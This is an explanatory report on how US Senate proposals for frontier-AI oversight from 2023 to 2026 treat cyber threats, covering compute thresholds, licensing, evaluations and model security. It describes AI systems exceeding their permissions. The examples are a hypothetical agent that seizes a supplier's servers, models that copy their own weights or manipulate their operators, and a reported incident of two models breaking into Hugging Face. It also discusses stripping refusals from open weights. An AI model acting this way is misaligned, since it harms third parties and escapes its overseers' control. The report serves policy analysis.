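# Cyber threats in US Senate proposals for federal oversight of frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

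## What the proposals regulate and what "cyber" can mean in them

Since 2023, US senators have proposed a series of plans for federal oversight of frontier models, the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time. Much of the concern behind these plans is about national security. At a hearing in September 2023, witnesses told a Senate subcommittee that advanced models could contribute to extreme national security risks and that the government might lack the legal authority to respond. Several of the proposals that followed name "cyber" threats alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

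In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published an outline, the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*. That December the four and Maggie Hassan introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* dates from July 2026, and by September 2026 senators were negotiating another bill. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

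A Senate bill starts in committee, and most bills never leave it. S. 5616 and S. 2938 both went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. If the committee approves a bill, the full Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 members to agree to end debate before it can vote on the bill. The Senate can also pass a bill immediately by unanimous consent, but a single senator can block this by objecting. The House must then pass the same text and the president must sign it. A bill that has not completed these steps when the two-year Congress ends expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

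### Frontier models and the 10^26 line

"Frontier model" has no agreed definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists three approaches. Some definitions cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones at the time. Others cover highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. The third approach, which governments have often preferred, is based on the amount of computation used in training. The April 2024 framework, S. 5616 and S. 2938 all start from that amount. Warner's bill sets no computation threshold and instead covers any model that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health.

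To train a model, a developer runs a large body of data through it while computers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing it with the speed of the machines. They give the example of a single Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. If it runs for a week, it completes about 1.9×10^20 operations. To reach 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros, a developer would need about 530,000 of those chips for a week or about 10,000 for a year, assuming every chip runs at its full rated speed throughout.

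The Senate proposals took their training compute threshold of 10^26 operations from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which has since been revoked. The threshold appeals to legislators mostly for practical reasons. As Heim and Koessler explain, models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the compute before training begins, so a law can impose duties before the model exists. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check the figure. Compute also tracks cost, so the threshold keeps small firms out of scope. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, associated the US threshold with training runs of about $100 million and thought very few US companies had yet spent that much on one.

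In April 2024, no model whose training compute outsiders could estimate had crossed the threshold. The research group Epoch AI found that the first to cross it was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Romney and his colleagues were therefore setting a threshold for future models, but a bill with the same threshold in late 2026 would apply to products already on sale.

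A compute threshold also depends on which operations count. Developers usually train a model in one very large run, called pre-training, and then improve it in later rounds. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because developers repeat the later rounds many times. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, counts the later rounds as well. A model that needed 8×10^25 operations for pre-training and 3×10^25 afterwards would exceed a 10^26 threshold only if the later rounds counted. S. 5616 refers to a "total quantity of compute power" but does not specify which rounds that total includes.

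Heim and Koessler defend the threshold only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Some models above it will be harmless and some below it dangerous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) and *Beyond Training* (2026) both point out that developers can now also raise a model's abilities by using more computation when it runs.

### Three meanings of "cyber"

The April 2024 framework uses "cyber" in three ways. "Cyber" is one of four extreme threats, "cybersecurity" is a purpose for which a developer might build a model, and "cybersecurity standards" are meant to keep models from leaking or being stolen. S. 5616 defines fifteen terms, but "cyber" is not one of them. A reader has to work out from context which of the three problems a passage addresses.

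Cyber misuse means that a person uses a model to break into, damage or spy on computer systems. For example, a man with a grudge against a hospital and no hacking skill might ask a model for a program that gets past the hospital's login page and locks its patient records. If the model writes the program, the man has still chosen the target and given the order. A regulator needs to know how much the model added to what he could have done without it, which specialists call uplift. The fitting duty is for developers to test the model before release and adopt safeguards, such as training it to refuse these requests or limiting who may use it.

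In an autonomous cyberattack, no person orders the attack. For example, a company might leave an AI agent to speed up a slow database overnight. The agent finds a password for a supplier's server, logs in and takes over the supplier's machines to get more computing power. A regulator would learn little about this risk from testing how far amateurs get with the model's help. The developer has to monitor what the model does when left alone and be able to shut it down. These precautions have to start before release because developers first run new models inside their own companies.

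This second problem was prominent in Congress by July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models. According to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), two House members had a bill ready within days that would have let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow a dangerous model. It would also have required companies to build the technical means to do so.

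Model security means protecting the model itself. A thief, perhaps working for a foreign intelligence service, who copies the weights from a developer's servers can run the model beyond the developer's monitoring and retrain it until it no longer refuses any request. Testing the model's answers would not reveal that the servers were badly guarded, so the remedy is a security standard for the developer's premises, staff and networks. That standard does not address misuse by a malicious subscriber, who can use the model without stealing it.

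The FRONTIER Act separates these problems. One clause covers help with a "cyber weapon", another covers a cyberattack that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention", and unauthorized access to model weights appears in a separate list of incidents. SB 53, a California law on frontier models in force since January 2026, is narrower. *California's SB 53*, a summary by the Future of Privacy Forum, includes two entries in the law's list of catastrophic risks: expert-level help with CBRN weapons, and cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention. A small difference in wording can decide whether a law covers the most familiar kind of cyber harm, an attack directed by a person. If someone directs an attack on a hospital with a model's help, the attack fits neither of those entries, however much the model helped.

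### The duties a bill can impose

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. Under S. 5616, the government would design the test and the developer would carry it out. Under S. 2938, the Department of Energy would run the testing programme and developers would have to take part. A test result alone does not restrict a developer, so the effect of testing depends largely on the consequences the bill attaches to the result.

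The strictest consequence is a licence, which a developer must obtain before releasing a model. The April 2024 framework proposed tiered licences. A developer could publish the weights of a low-risk model for anyone to download, but could release a riskier model only to vetted customers or for limited public use.

S. 5616 provides for a government review before deployment and lets the reviewing official prohibit a release, but it does not require a licence. The difference matters when an agency is slow, short of staff or unwilling to decide. Under a licensing system, the developer cannot release the model until the agency approves it, whereas an agency that has only a power to prohibit must act to stop a developer that has met the bill's other requirements. Warner's bill is weaker still on this point. It requires the developer to give the National Security Agency access to a model at least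 21 days before release, but lets the developer ignore any guidance the agency then offers.

A government can also have the power to intervene at any time. A summary of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes emergency orders that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless renewed. Such an order could cover a developer's internal use, so unlike a licence for release, it could apply to a model that carries out an autonomous attack before any customer has used it.

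Security standards and reporting duties govern the developer's conduct. Under S. 5616, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body that helps protect civilian networks, would develop or identify standards for safeguarding model weights. The framework would have had developers notify the government before they began training a frontier model, giving officials months of warning. Developers might also have had to report their safeguards. A report of a theft or an attack comes after the damage, but it may still help others protect themselves.

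Liability also applies after the event, when a developer that failed in a legal duty may have to pay for the harm. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to place a duty of care on AI companies, an obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, alongside a power to block unsafe models. Liability does not require the government to judge each model in advance, but it is hard to prove for cyber harm because the victim of a break-in often cannot tell who was responsible, let alone which model the intruder used.

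### Two invented models

Two invented models, A and B, will serve to compare the proposals. All the figures for them are invented too.

Model A is a general-purpose model that writes, translates, programs and answers questions. Its developer trained it with 2×10^26 operations, twice the usual threshold. Model B is built only to find flaws in software, and its developer trained it with 5×10^25 operations, half the threshold. B is as good as A at finding flaws. Attackers and defenders both need this skill, since they have to find a flaw before they can exploit or repair it.

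These sizes are realistic for models of 2025. Epoch AI put Grok-3 at 4.6×10^26 operations and speculatively estimated Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at 5×10^25, the same as B. A law with only the 10^26 threshold would cover A and leave out B, even though both would be equally helpful to a hacker looking for a way into a system.

In a hypothetical test, people with little training try to break into a computer network set up for practice. The table gives the number who succeed out of every 100.

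| Help available | Successes per 100 people |
|---|---|
| No AI | 5 |
| Models below the compute threshold | 15 |
| Above-threshold models already on sale | 28 |
| Model A | 30 |

The test covers only cyber misuse, so A's developer would not learn from it whether A might attack a system unprompted or whether a thief could copy A's weights.

Even for misuse, the meaning of the result depends on the comparison. A adds 25 successes per 100 compared with people working without AI, 15 compared with models below the threshold, and 2 compared with the above-threshold models already on sale. It makes amateurs six times as likely to succeed as they would be without AI, but barely changes the danger compared with its rivals, so a regulator making the latter comparison could reasonably ask what blocking it would achieve.

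## April 2024: a proposed licence for frontier models, with cyber as one of four threats

Most of what the April 2024 framework proposed had come up seven months earlier at a Senate hearing. On September 19, 2023, three researchers testified about advanced technology and national security before a subcommittee chaired by Maggie Hassan, with Mitt Romney as its senior Republican. According to the transcript, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Advanced Technology* (2023), Romney was more terrified than optimistic about AI. He mentioned a suggestion that experts look for ways to abuse each new generation of AI before its developer released it. He also wanted to put someone in charge, perhaps a new agency, because he doubted that senators could work out the technical safeguards.

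### Cyber and licensing in September 2023

Cyber was a minor subject that day. Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, named cyber weapons alongside bioweapons and nuclear weapons as threats that broadly capable AI could hasten, but he would have focused mostly on biology. He explained that someone who knows how to build a nuclear bomb still has to obtain fissile material, whereas a pandemic needs only human cells to multiply in. The same reasoning applies to cyber weapons, because an attacker needs no rare material to make one. Alstott did not develop that point, though he called cyber weapons an obvious case in which a terrorist group could cause a lot of trouble.

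Dewey Murdick, who directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave cyber more weight. AI runs on computer systems, so its spread gives intruders more to attack, and he expected many of the threats from terrorists and criminals to be cyber threats. The third witness was Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, whose examples of dangerous technologies that were becoming cheap were drones, engineered pathogens and forged media.

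The witnesses also differed on who should need permission, and for what. *Advanced Technology*, Allen's written testimony (2023), called for a licensing regime for the most advanced models and for cloud companies to check the identity of customers who develop or use them. Murdick suggested licensing users. He thought the government could require people who want access to certain models to show that they can handle them, as drivers must with cars. Alstott compared frontier models to rocket launches, which the Federal Aviation Administration reviews in advance. He wanted independent assessments before training, during training and before release, with the option of withholding a model that was not safe enough.

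Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had announced a licensing plan of their own on September 7. The text published by Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To obtain a licence, a developer would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and the reporting of harmful incidents. The senators gave OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example of a general-purpose model, and it was already in wide use, so their licence would have applied to existing products from the start.

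The plan does not contain the word "cyber" or mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Its national security section proposed export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries. Blumenthal presented the plan at a hearing on September 12, where he linked that section to foreign interference in American democracy and to human rights abuses, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. The plan did not specify what developers' tests should look for, so the oversight body could have decided whether to include hacking skills.

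### The 10^26 figure in Executive Order 14110

Alstott (2023) also proposed, in his written testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, that oversight begin at a threshold of 10^26 operations, several times more than any developer had used until then. Six weeks later, on October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which contained the same figure.

The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers had to report to the government. Until the secretary did so, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order set no lower threshold for models specialized in cybersecurity.

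The order described cyber danger more precisely than the senators would in April. Its central term, "dual-use foundation model", meant a broadly applicable model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples in the definition included models that enable "powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets, and models that evade human control through deception.

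Developers above the threshold had to report to the government how they protected the training process and the model weights. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model or try to draw harmful output from it. Until official guidance on red-teaming existed, developers had to include the results of any tests of the model's ability to find software flaws and write programs to exploit them. They did not need government approval to release a model.

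A later president can also cancel an executive order without Congress's approval. President Trump rescinded this one on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. In April 2024, the four senators had asked for a permanent framework, which only a law could provide.

### The letter and its evidence on cyber

Romney, Reed, Moran and King presented their two-page framework on April 16, 2024, attached to a letter to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group, Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young (U.S. Senate, 2024). They wanted any comprehensive legislation to include measures against catastrophic risks from biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. They acknowledged that AI could also worsen disinformation, fraud, bias and threats to privacy, but left those problems to other proposals.

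The senators relied heavily on officials to show that the danger was real. They cited the Departments of Defense and State, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and senior officials from four other bodies, including Jen Easterly, then director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The letter attributes to all of them the view that advanced AI poses national security risks, including the development of the four kinds of weapon. This may overstate their agreement on cyber, since the Defense Department source, for example, was a review of biodefence.

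A few statements did address cyber directly. The Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office expected AI to help attackers carry out larger, faster and more evasive cyberattacks. Christopher Wray, then FBI director, warned that attackers would soon develop more powerful and more easily customized capabilities. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory had told another Senate committee that a small group with sufficiently powerful AI tools could secretly develop "a novel chemical, biological, or cyber threat". A British government department thought frontier AI would almost certainly keep lowering the barriers for less sophisticated attackers.

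All four statements concern cyber misuse, but they describe two kinds of uplift. A model may help an amateur break into a network for the first time, or it may help a criminal gang that already knows how to do so attack fifty hospitals in the time it used to need for one. The practice-network test invented for Model A would detect the amateur's gain but not the gang's. The senators did not say which kind of uplift a developer should guard against, or how much help was too much.

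The evidence was also thinner on cyber than on biology. For biological weapons, the senators could point to work by RAND, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and university researchers on what certain models might help people do. Their cyber passage quotes forecasts but gives no measurement of how much better attackers performed with AI. It acknowledges that powerful models may help defenders too.

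The senators never defined "cyber". In the letter they wrote mostly about cyber "weapons", and in the attached framework about cyber "threats". A program that wipes a power company's computers is plausibly both. An email that tricks an employee into giving away a password is a threat, but few people would call it a weapon. A developer would need to know whether its safeguards had to stop such emails.

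The sponsors gave no definition, although there was expertise among them. *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Office of Senator King, 2024) identified King as co-chair of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, whose recommendations led to the creation of a National Cyber Director.

The list of four threats omitted radiological weapons, although the letter described a researcher who had obtained instructions from a language model for a dirty bomb, a device that scatters radioactive material. The senators added radiological threats when they turned the framework into a bill.

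### Which models would need a licence

The framework applied to a model only if it was trained using more than 10^26 operations and was either broadly capable and general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

Model A, a general-purpose model above the threshold, meets both conditions. It does not matter whether its developer ever thought about cybersecurity.

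Model B is built for cybersecurity, so it meets the second condition, but at 5×10^25 operations it falls below the threshold. Its developer would not have to notify the government, adopt safeguards or apply for a licence, and could publish the model's weights for anyone to download.

The mention of cybersecurity in the scope test therefore had little effect. It could bring in only specialized models above the threshold, and no known model was yet that large. It also depended on the developer's intention rather than the model's ability, and it did not distinguish attack from defence, so a company with a huge model for repairing hospital software would still have needed a licence.

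Executive Order 14110 offered a possible remedy, a lower threshold of 10^23 for biological models. If the senators had applied that figure to models intended for cybersecurity, B would have exceeded it by a factor of 500. Lowering the general threshold to, for example, 4×10^25 would also have covered B, along with every general-purpose model of similar size, including those not especially capable of hacking. The framework provided for regular reviews of the 10^26 figure, so officials might eventually have lowered it, but it contained nothing about separate thresholds for specialized models.

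### Duties from hardware to release

The framework divided oversight into hardware, development and deployment, much as Alstott had done at the hearing.

Under the hardware duties, companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI would report large purchases or large-scale use to the oversight body and check who their customers were, with particular attention to foreigners. This could expose a hostile government or criminal group that wanted to train its own hacking model on American machines. Executive Order 14110 had stated that purpose in its rules for cloud companies, which concerned foreign customers who might train models for "malicious cyber-enabled activity". Customer checks would not prevent an autonomous cyberattack by a model that a reputable customer had trained in good faith.

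The senators suggested that the reporting level might follow the order, which had set it at a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. Running at full speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. It could train B in about six days, so a cloud company might have had to report B's developer as a large customer even though B needed no licence. But under the order's figure, no report would be required if the developer rented a cluster one-tenth as large and trained B for about 58 days.

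During development, the duties passed to the company making the model, which first had to give notice before training. The notice didn't resolve the threat in any sense of "cyber", though it covered them all, because the framework gave officials no stated power to stop the training.

The developer would also have to build in safeguards against the four threats. The framework did not name specific safeguards. For cyber, the obvious ones, such as refusals, address misuse.

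Under a separate duty, developers would have to follow cybersecurity standards to protect their models. Alstott had asked for security requirements that also covered the people handling the hardware, not only those handling the code. Many developers keep their weights on machines owned by a cloud company, but the framework imposed security standards only on developers. It used "could" for a further requirement that developers report on their security and safeguards, which is weaker than the "would" it used for most other duties.

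Before releasing a model, the developer would undergo an evaluation and obtain a licence. This was the strictest part of the framework, but the evaluation would consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four threats. A developer that left its servers poorly protected would breach the security standards, yet the evaluation as written gave officials no reason to refuse it a licence. The framework did not mention a penalty for breaking the standards or any of its other rules.

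The tiered licence would allow open release of the weights for low-risk models and restrict riskier ones to vetted customers or limited public use. The senators did not specify the number of tiers or the boundaries between them.

The tiers matter for cyber because the effectiveness of safeguards depends on how people obtain the model. Suppose the 30 successes per 100 in the invented test came from an unprotected version of Model A. Its developer then trains it to refuse harmful requests, and the number falls to 8. If customers can reach A only through the developer's servers, the refusals stay in place. If the developer publishes the weights, a capable user can retrain A until it no longer refuses and share the result, which brings the number back to 30. The same safeguards could therefore justify a licence for limited public use but be worthless under one for open release. Evaluators would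 have to examine what A could do without its refusals, even though the framework limited them to looking at safeguards.

Limiting access to vetted customers also suits a skill that defenders need. A hospital's security staff may ask a model to find the weak point in a login page, just as an attacker would. If the model refused everyone, it would deny help to the staff as well as the attacker, whereas a developer that has checked its customers can let the staff use it. Murdick's idea of licensing users would have served a similar purpose, with the government rather than the developer deciding who qualified.

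The framework had less to offer against autonomous cyberattacks. One could read its "safeguards" against "cyber" threats to include monitoring a model and being able to shut it down, but the letter was about terrorists, hostile states and other people who might misuse AI. The timing of the licence was also a problem, because no evaluation had to take place while a developer was running a new model inside the company. Alstott had proposed earlier tests, at regular intervals during training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, asked the senators to add systems that are hard to control in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024).

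### Who would grant the licence

In September, Romney had asked the witnesses who should be responsible. Alstott replied that no part of the government had clear authority over an AI system that would predictably kill millions of people. He suggested an independent agency, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Commerce or the Department of Energy. The April framework also listed four options, but included an interagency body instead of Homeland Security.

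| Candidate | What the senators said in its favour | What it offered on cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Interagency body | Experts from several agencies, with coordination between them | Access to the cyber specialists of any agency that took part |
| Department of Commerce | Could use its standards institute (NIST) and its export control bureau | NIST was already working on guidance for testing AI for cyber harm |
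| Department of Energy | Supercomputing, national laboratories, experience with classified information | Work on tests for AI threats to critical infrastructure |
| New agency | No need to fit new risks into existing agencies' responsibilities | Nothing at first, until it hired or borrowed specialists |

The senators would have modelled the interagency body on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, through which several departments jointly review foreign investments for security risks. This was the easiest way to involve cyber specialists from across the government, but several agencies would have had to agree before a developer got an answer.

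The case for the Energy Department on cyber was weaker than the letter suggested. The senators wrote that Executive Order 14110 required the department to develop tools for assessing "CBRN, cyber, and related security threats". The order's list covers nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure and energy-security threats, but does not include the word "cyber". Cyber threats overlap with critical infrastructure threats, since an attacker can shut down a power grid through its computers. But bombing a power line is not a cyberattack, and stealing a company's files may not endanger any critical infrastructure.

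The senators did not explain why they left out Homeland Security, even though it houses the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. At the hearing, Romney had remarked that the department already had "so much on their plate".

The senators wanted whichever body Congress chose to have AI scientists and engineers, as well as specialists in all four threats, whom other agencies could lend. Borrowing staff would have made the choice of agency less important for cyber, if there were enough people to borrow. Allen had warned at the hearing that the government was badly short of AI talent, and that the whole agency enforcing US export controls had only about 300 people. A new agency would have taken the longest to be ready. Murdick (2023), in *Written testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick*, told Congress to consider the time and money needed to set one up, and not to let that delay other action.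 The senators eventually chose Commerce, where their December bill would create a review office, according to the Office of Senator Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

### A proposal without legal force

Nobody ever had to obtain one of these licences. The framework was attached to a letter rather than introduced as a bill, so the Senate had nothing to vote on. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Senator Reed's office, Romney said he hoped it would be "a starting point for discussion". The trade publication MeriTalk also reported that it was not yet formal legislation.

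AGORA, an online database of AI laws and policy documents, mistakenly lists the framework as enacted by the federal government on April 16, 2024, the day the senators sent the letter. The framework was an outline by senators, with the same legal standing as the Blumenthal–Hawley plan, which AGORA correctly lists as proposed (*Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023). Anyone who relied on the database could conclude that American developers have needed a federal licence for frontier models since 2024.

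The senators invited comments from companies, experts and the public until May 17, 2024. The bill they introduced that December, S. 5616, replaced the licence with a government review.

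## The 2024 dispute over listing cyber with weapons of mass destruction

On May 15, 2024, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published its own plan, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which became known as the road map. Romney and his colleagues had addressed their framework to the senators in this group, and the period for comments on it was due to close two days later. The group had heard from more than 150 experts at nine forums the previous autumn. The road map listed subjects on which the group saw enough agreement for Senate committees to start work, but the committees did not have to follow it.

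### Cyber in the road map

The working group treated CBRN weapons as threats that AI could make worse, and warned about bioweapons in particular. It supported funding for the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Energy to assess and reduce those threats, and for safeguards against dangerous synthetic materials and pathogens.

The group did not list cyber among these threats. In its national security chapter, it asked for legislation "bolstering the use of AI in U.S. cyber capabilities", which treats cyber as a capability for the United States to improve. Elsewhere it used the word for protection, such as security standards for AI systems and grants to help secure elections. It came closest to model security when it asked committees to work out when a model would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as the Energy Department does with nuclear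 weapons data. None of these proposals addresses criminals who use a model to hack targets such as hospitals.

The group also left out the licence. It encouraged companies not to release systems that fell short of industry standards, and it asked committees to specify when the law should require an evaluation before release. It preferred rules based on a model's capabilities over rules based on compute, but accepted substitute measures where tests were not yet good enough.

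Frazier (2024) reported in *The Road to Regulating AI* that critics faulted the road map for focusing on innovation and lacking detail. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, feared that leaving the work to committees would delay legislation until it was too late. It wanted the most advanced models to be licensed and assessed before release. Romney thought his own proposal was unlikely to pass in 2024 "because we move as slow as molasses", according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024).

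### Harm without a malicious user

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent its comments on the last day. It welcomed the framework as one of the first in Congress to deal directly with extreme risks from AI, but it objected mainly that the senators had considered only misuse. MIRI argued that a sufficiently capable model could cause a catastrophe even if everyone who used it meant well.

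MIRI argued that developers cannot reliably predict how a model will behave in a new situation, because they understand little of what goes on inside it, including what goals it may have acquired in training. Its example was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened users in 2023 although nobody at Microsoft had intended it to. The chatbot did little damage because it could do little except write, but MIRI expected the same kind of failure to do far more harm as models became more capable and acted more on their own.

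OpenAI and Anthropic had already acknowledged this risk in their safety policies and promised to test for it. Their examples included a model that launches a cyberattack to get more resources, one that copies its own weights elsewhere, and one that manipulates the people running it. An official could have read "cyber" in the framework to include the cyberattack, but manipulation fits none of the four threats. Self-copying might count as a leak under the framework's security standards, but MIRI wanted those standards to address it explicitly, since companies design most of their security to stop thieves rather than a model trying to get out.

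Like Alstott, MIRI asked for tests during development. The incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 supports this request. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* describes how two of the company's models broke into the data-sharing platform Hugging Face during an internal test.

The weakness of MIRI's proposal was that nobody knew how to carry out the evaluation it called for. Experts test for misuse by picking the most dangerous actions and seeing whether the model, or a novice using it, can complete them. Testing for autonomy would require them to establish everything the model can do, and MIRI admitted that there was no scientific way to tell when they had done so. A licensing body in 2024 would have had no agreed standard to apply. MIRI thought this was a reason to do the research sooner, not to leave the risk out.

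### Opposition to any licence

MIRI wanted a stronger framework, while other groups rejected licensing altogether. Chris Padilla, IBM's vice-president for government affairs, was discussing AI policy in general when he told reporters in June 2024 that the company opposed a licensing regime and that courts should hold developers and users liable for harm. Roll Call reported that he argued a large community could find dangers in an open model better than a single company could in its own product. IBM compared this approach to Linux, the open-source operating system.

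Open model weights are only partly comparable to open-source software. A programmer can read the code of Linux, find a mistake and correct it, but nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights that way, so outsiders mostly have to test the model's behaviour. If they find a danger, the developer cannot withdraw the copies that people have already downloaded. Liability is already hard to prove after a break-in, and it is even harder when the attacker runs the model on his own computer, because the developer has no record of what he did.

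The advocacy group Americans for Prosperity had attacked licensing in 2023, after a Senate hearing. Its paper *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* predicted that licences would hold back innovation, protect established companies from competition and help China catch up. It also objected on free speech grounds. American courts are very reluctant to let the government demand permission before publication, and a developer that releases model weights is publishing them. This objection is stronger for cyber than for nuclear weapons, because the law keeps nuclear weapons data secret, whereas security researchers routinely publish software flaws, sometimes with programs that exploit them, so that others can check their own systems.

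### The case for keeping cyber on the list

Like the senators, NIST, the federal standards institute, put cyber next to CBRN weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* quotes a NIST request for information that listed CBRN risks and help to "malign cyber actors" among the possible dangers of advanced models.

There is a good argument for listing cyber with weapons of mass destruction. In both cases a small group could harm many people, and a model might supply expertise that the group lacks. Cyber is more worrying in one respect. A model can describe how to grow a pathogen, but somebody still has to grow it. A program that breaks into computers is a finished weapon as soon as the model has written it, and an attacker can copy it at no cost and use it from another continent.

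In 2024 the senators had mostly forecasts to support their concern about cyber, but by late 2026 there was much better evidence. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) describe the company's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) called their gains some of the largest it had seen since it began testing. A wave of newly disclosed critical software flaws followed in October. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw this as when the cyber risks of AI began to materialize.

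### How cyber differs from CBRN

Defenders need the same cyber skills as attackers. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Flynn (2026), testifying to a Senate committee for the technology industry group ITI, likewise said that the latest models in general can repair flaws as well as find them. Biology also has defensive uses, such as vaccine research, but a hospital does not need to make nerve gas to protect itself. If a law had kept Mythos Preview from everyone, the flaws it found might have stayed open longer.

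The reply is that attackers can learn from the repairs. A published correction shows where the flaw was, and anyone who has not yet installed it is still vulnerable. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee et al., 2026) found that a freely available model could cheaply turn such corrections into working attacks. A hospital that updates its software once a month would be exposed to these attacks until its next update. This is a reason to give defenders access to a model before everyone else, but it does not justify withholding the model from them.

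Cyber harm also varies in severity, whereas a nuclear explosion is always severe. A cyberattack can do anything from stealing a streaming password to cutting off a city's electricity. A bill could cover only the severe harms. The software trade group BSA takes a similar position, that frontier safety rules should target material national security risks. But severity depends largely on the victim. The skill that gets an intruder into a florist's website may also get him into a water company's, and an evaluator testing the model cannot know which he will choose.

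Evaluators could focus on skills that petty criminals do not need. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, points out that opportunistic attackers still succeed by using flaws that have been public for years. He had seen no increase in the use of zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. If he is right, a model that discovers new flaws would help ordinary criminals little, because they already have enough ways in. It would help more in an attack on a well-defended target such as a power company, the kind of attack the senators had in mind.

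The third difference is that what people can do without the newest model changes unusually fast in cyber. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) when it came out in June 2026. CAISI soon found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, did better. By September, CAISI ranked Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, first.

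With help from Model A, the invented general-purpose model, 30 out of 100 amateurs break into the practice network. If 15 succeed with the best free model in January, A adds 15 successful break-ins. If 27 succeed with a new free model by August, A adds only 3, although A has not changed. An agency might therefore block A if it assessed the model in January but see no reason to if it did so in August.

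An agency could always compare what people can do with a new model to what they can do with no AI at all. That baseline would stay fairly stable, but the agency might block a model that is no more dangerous than several free ones. It would be better to compare the new model with what is available on the day of the decision, and to review any restriction when that changes. The agency would then have more work, because it would have to keep testing other companies' models.

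Cyberattacks are also frequent, whereas nobody has ever caused a pandemic with the help of AI. But thousands of small attacks provide little evidence about the chance of one that shuts down a national power grid. Their frequency is therefore a weak reason to treat cyber as ordinary crime that software companies, insurers and the police already have the experience to deal with.

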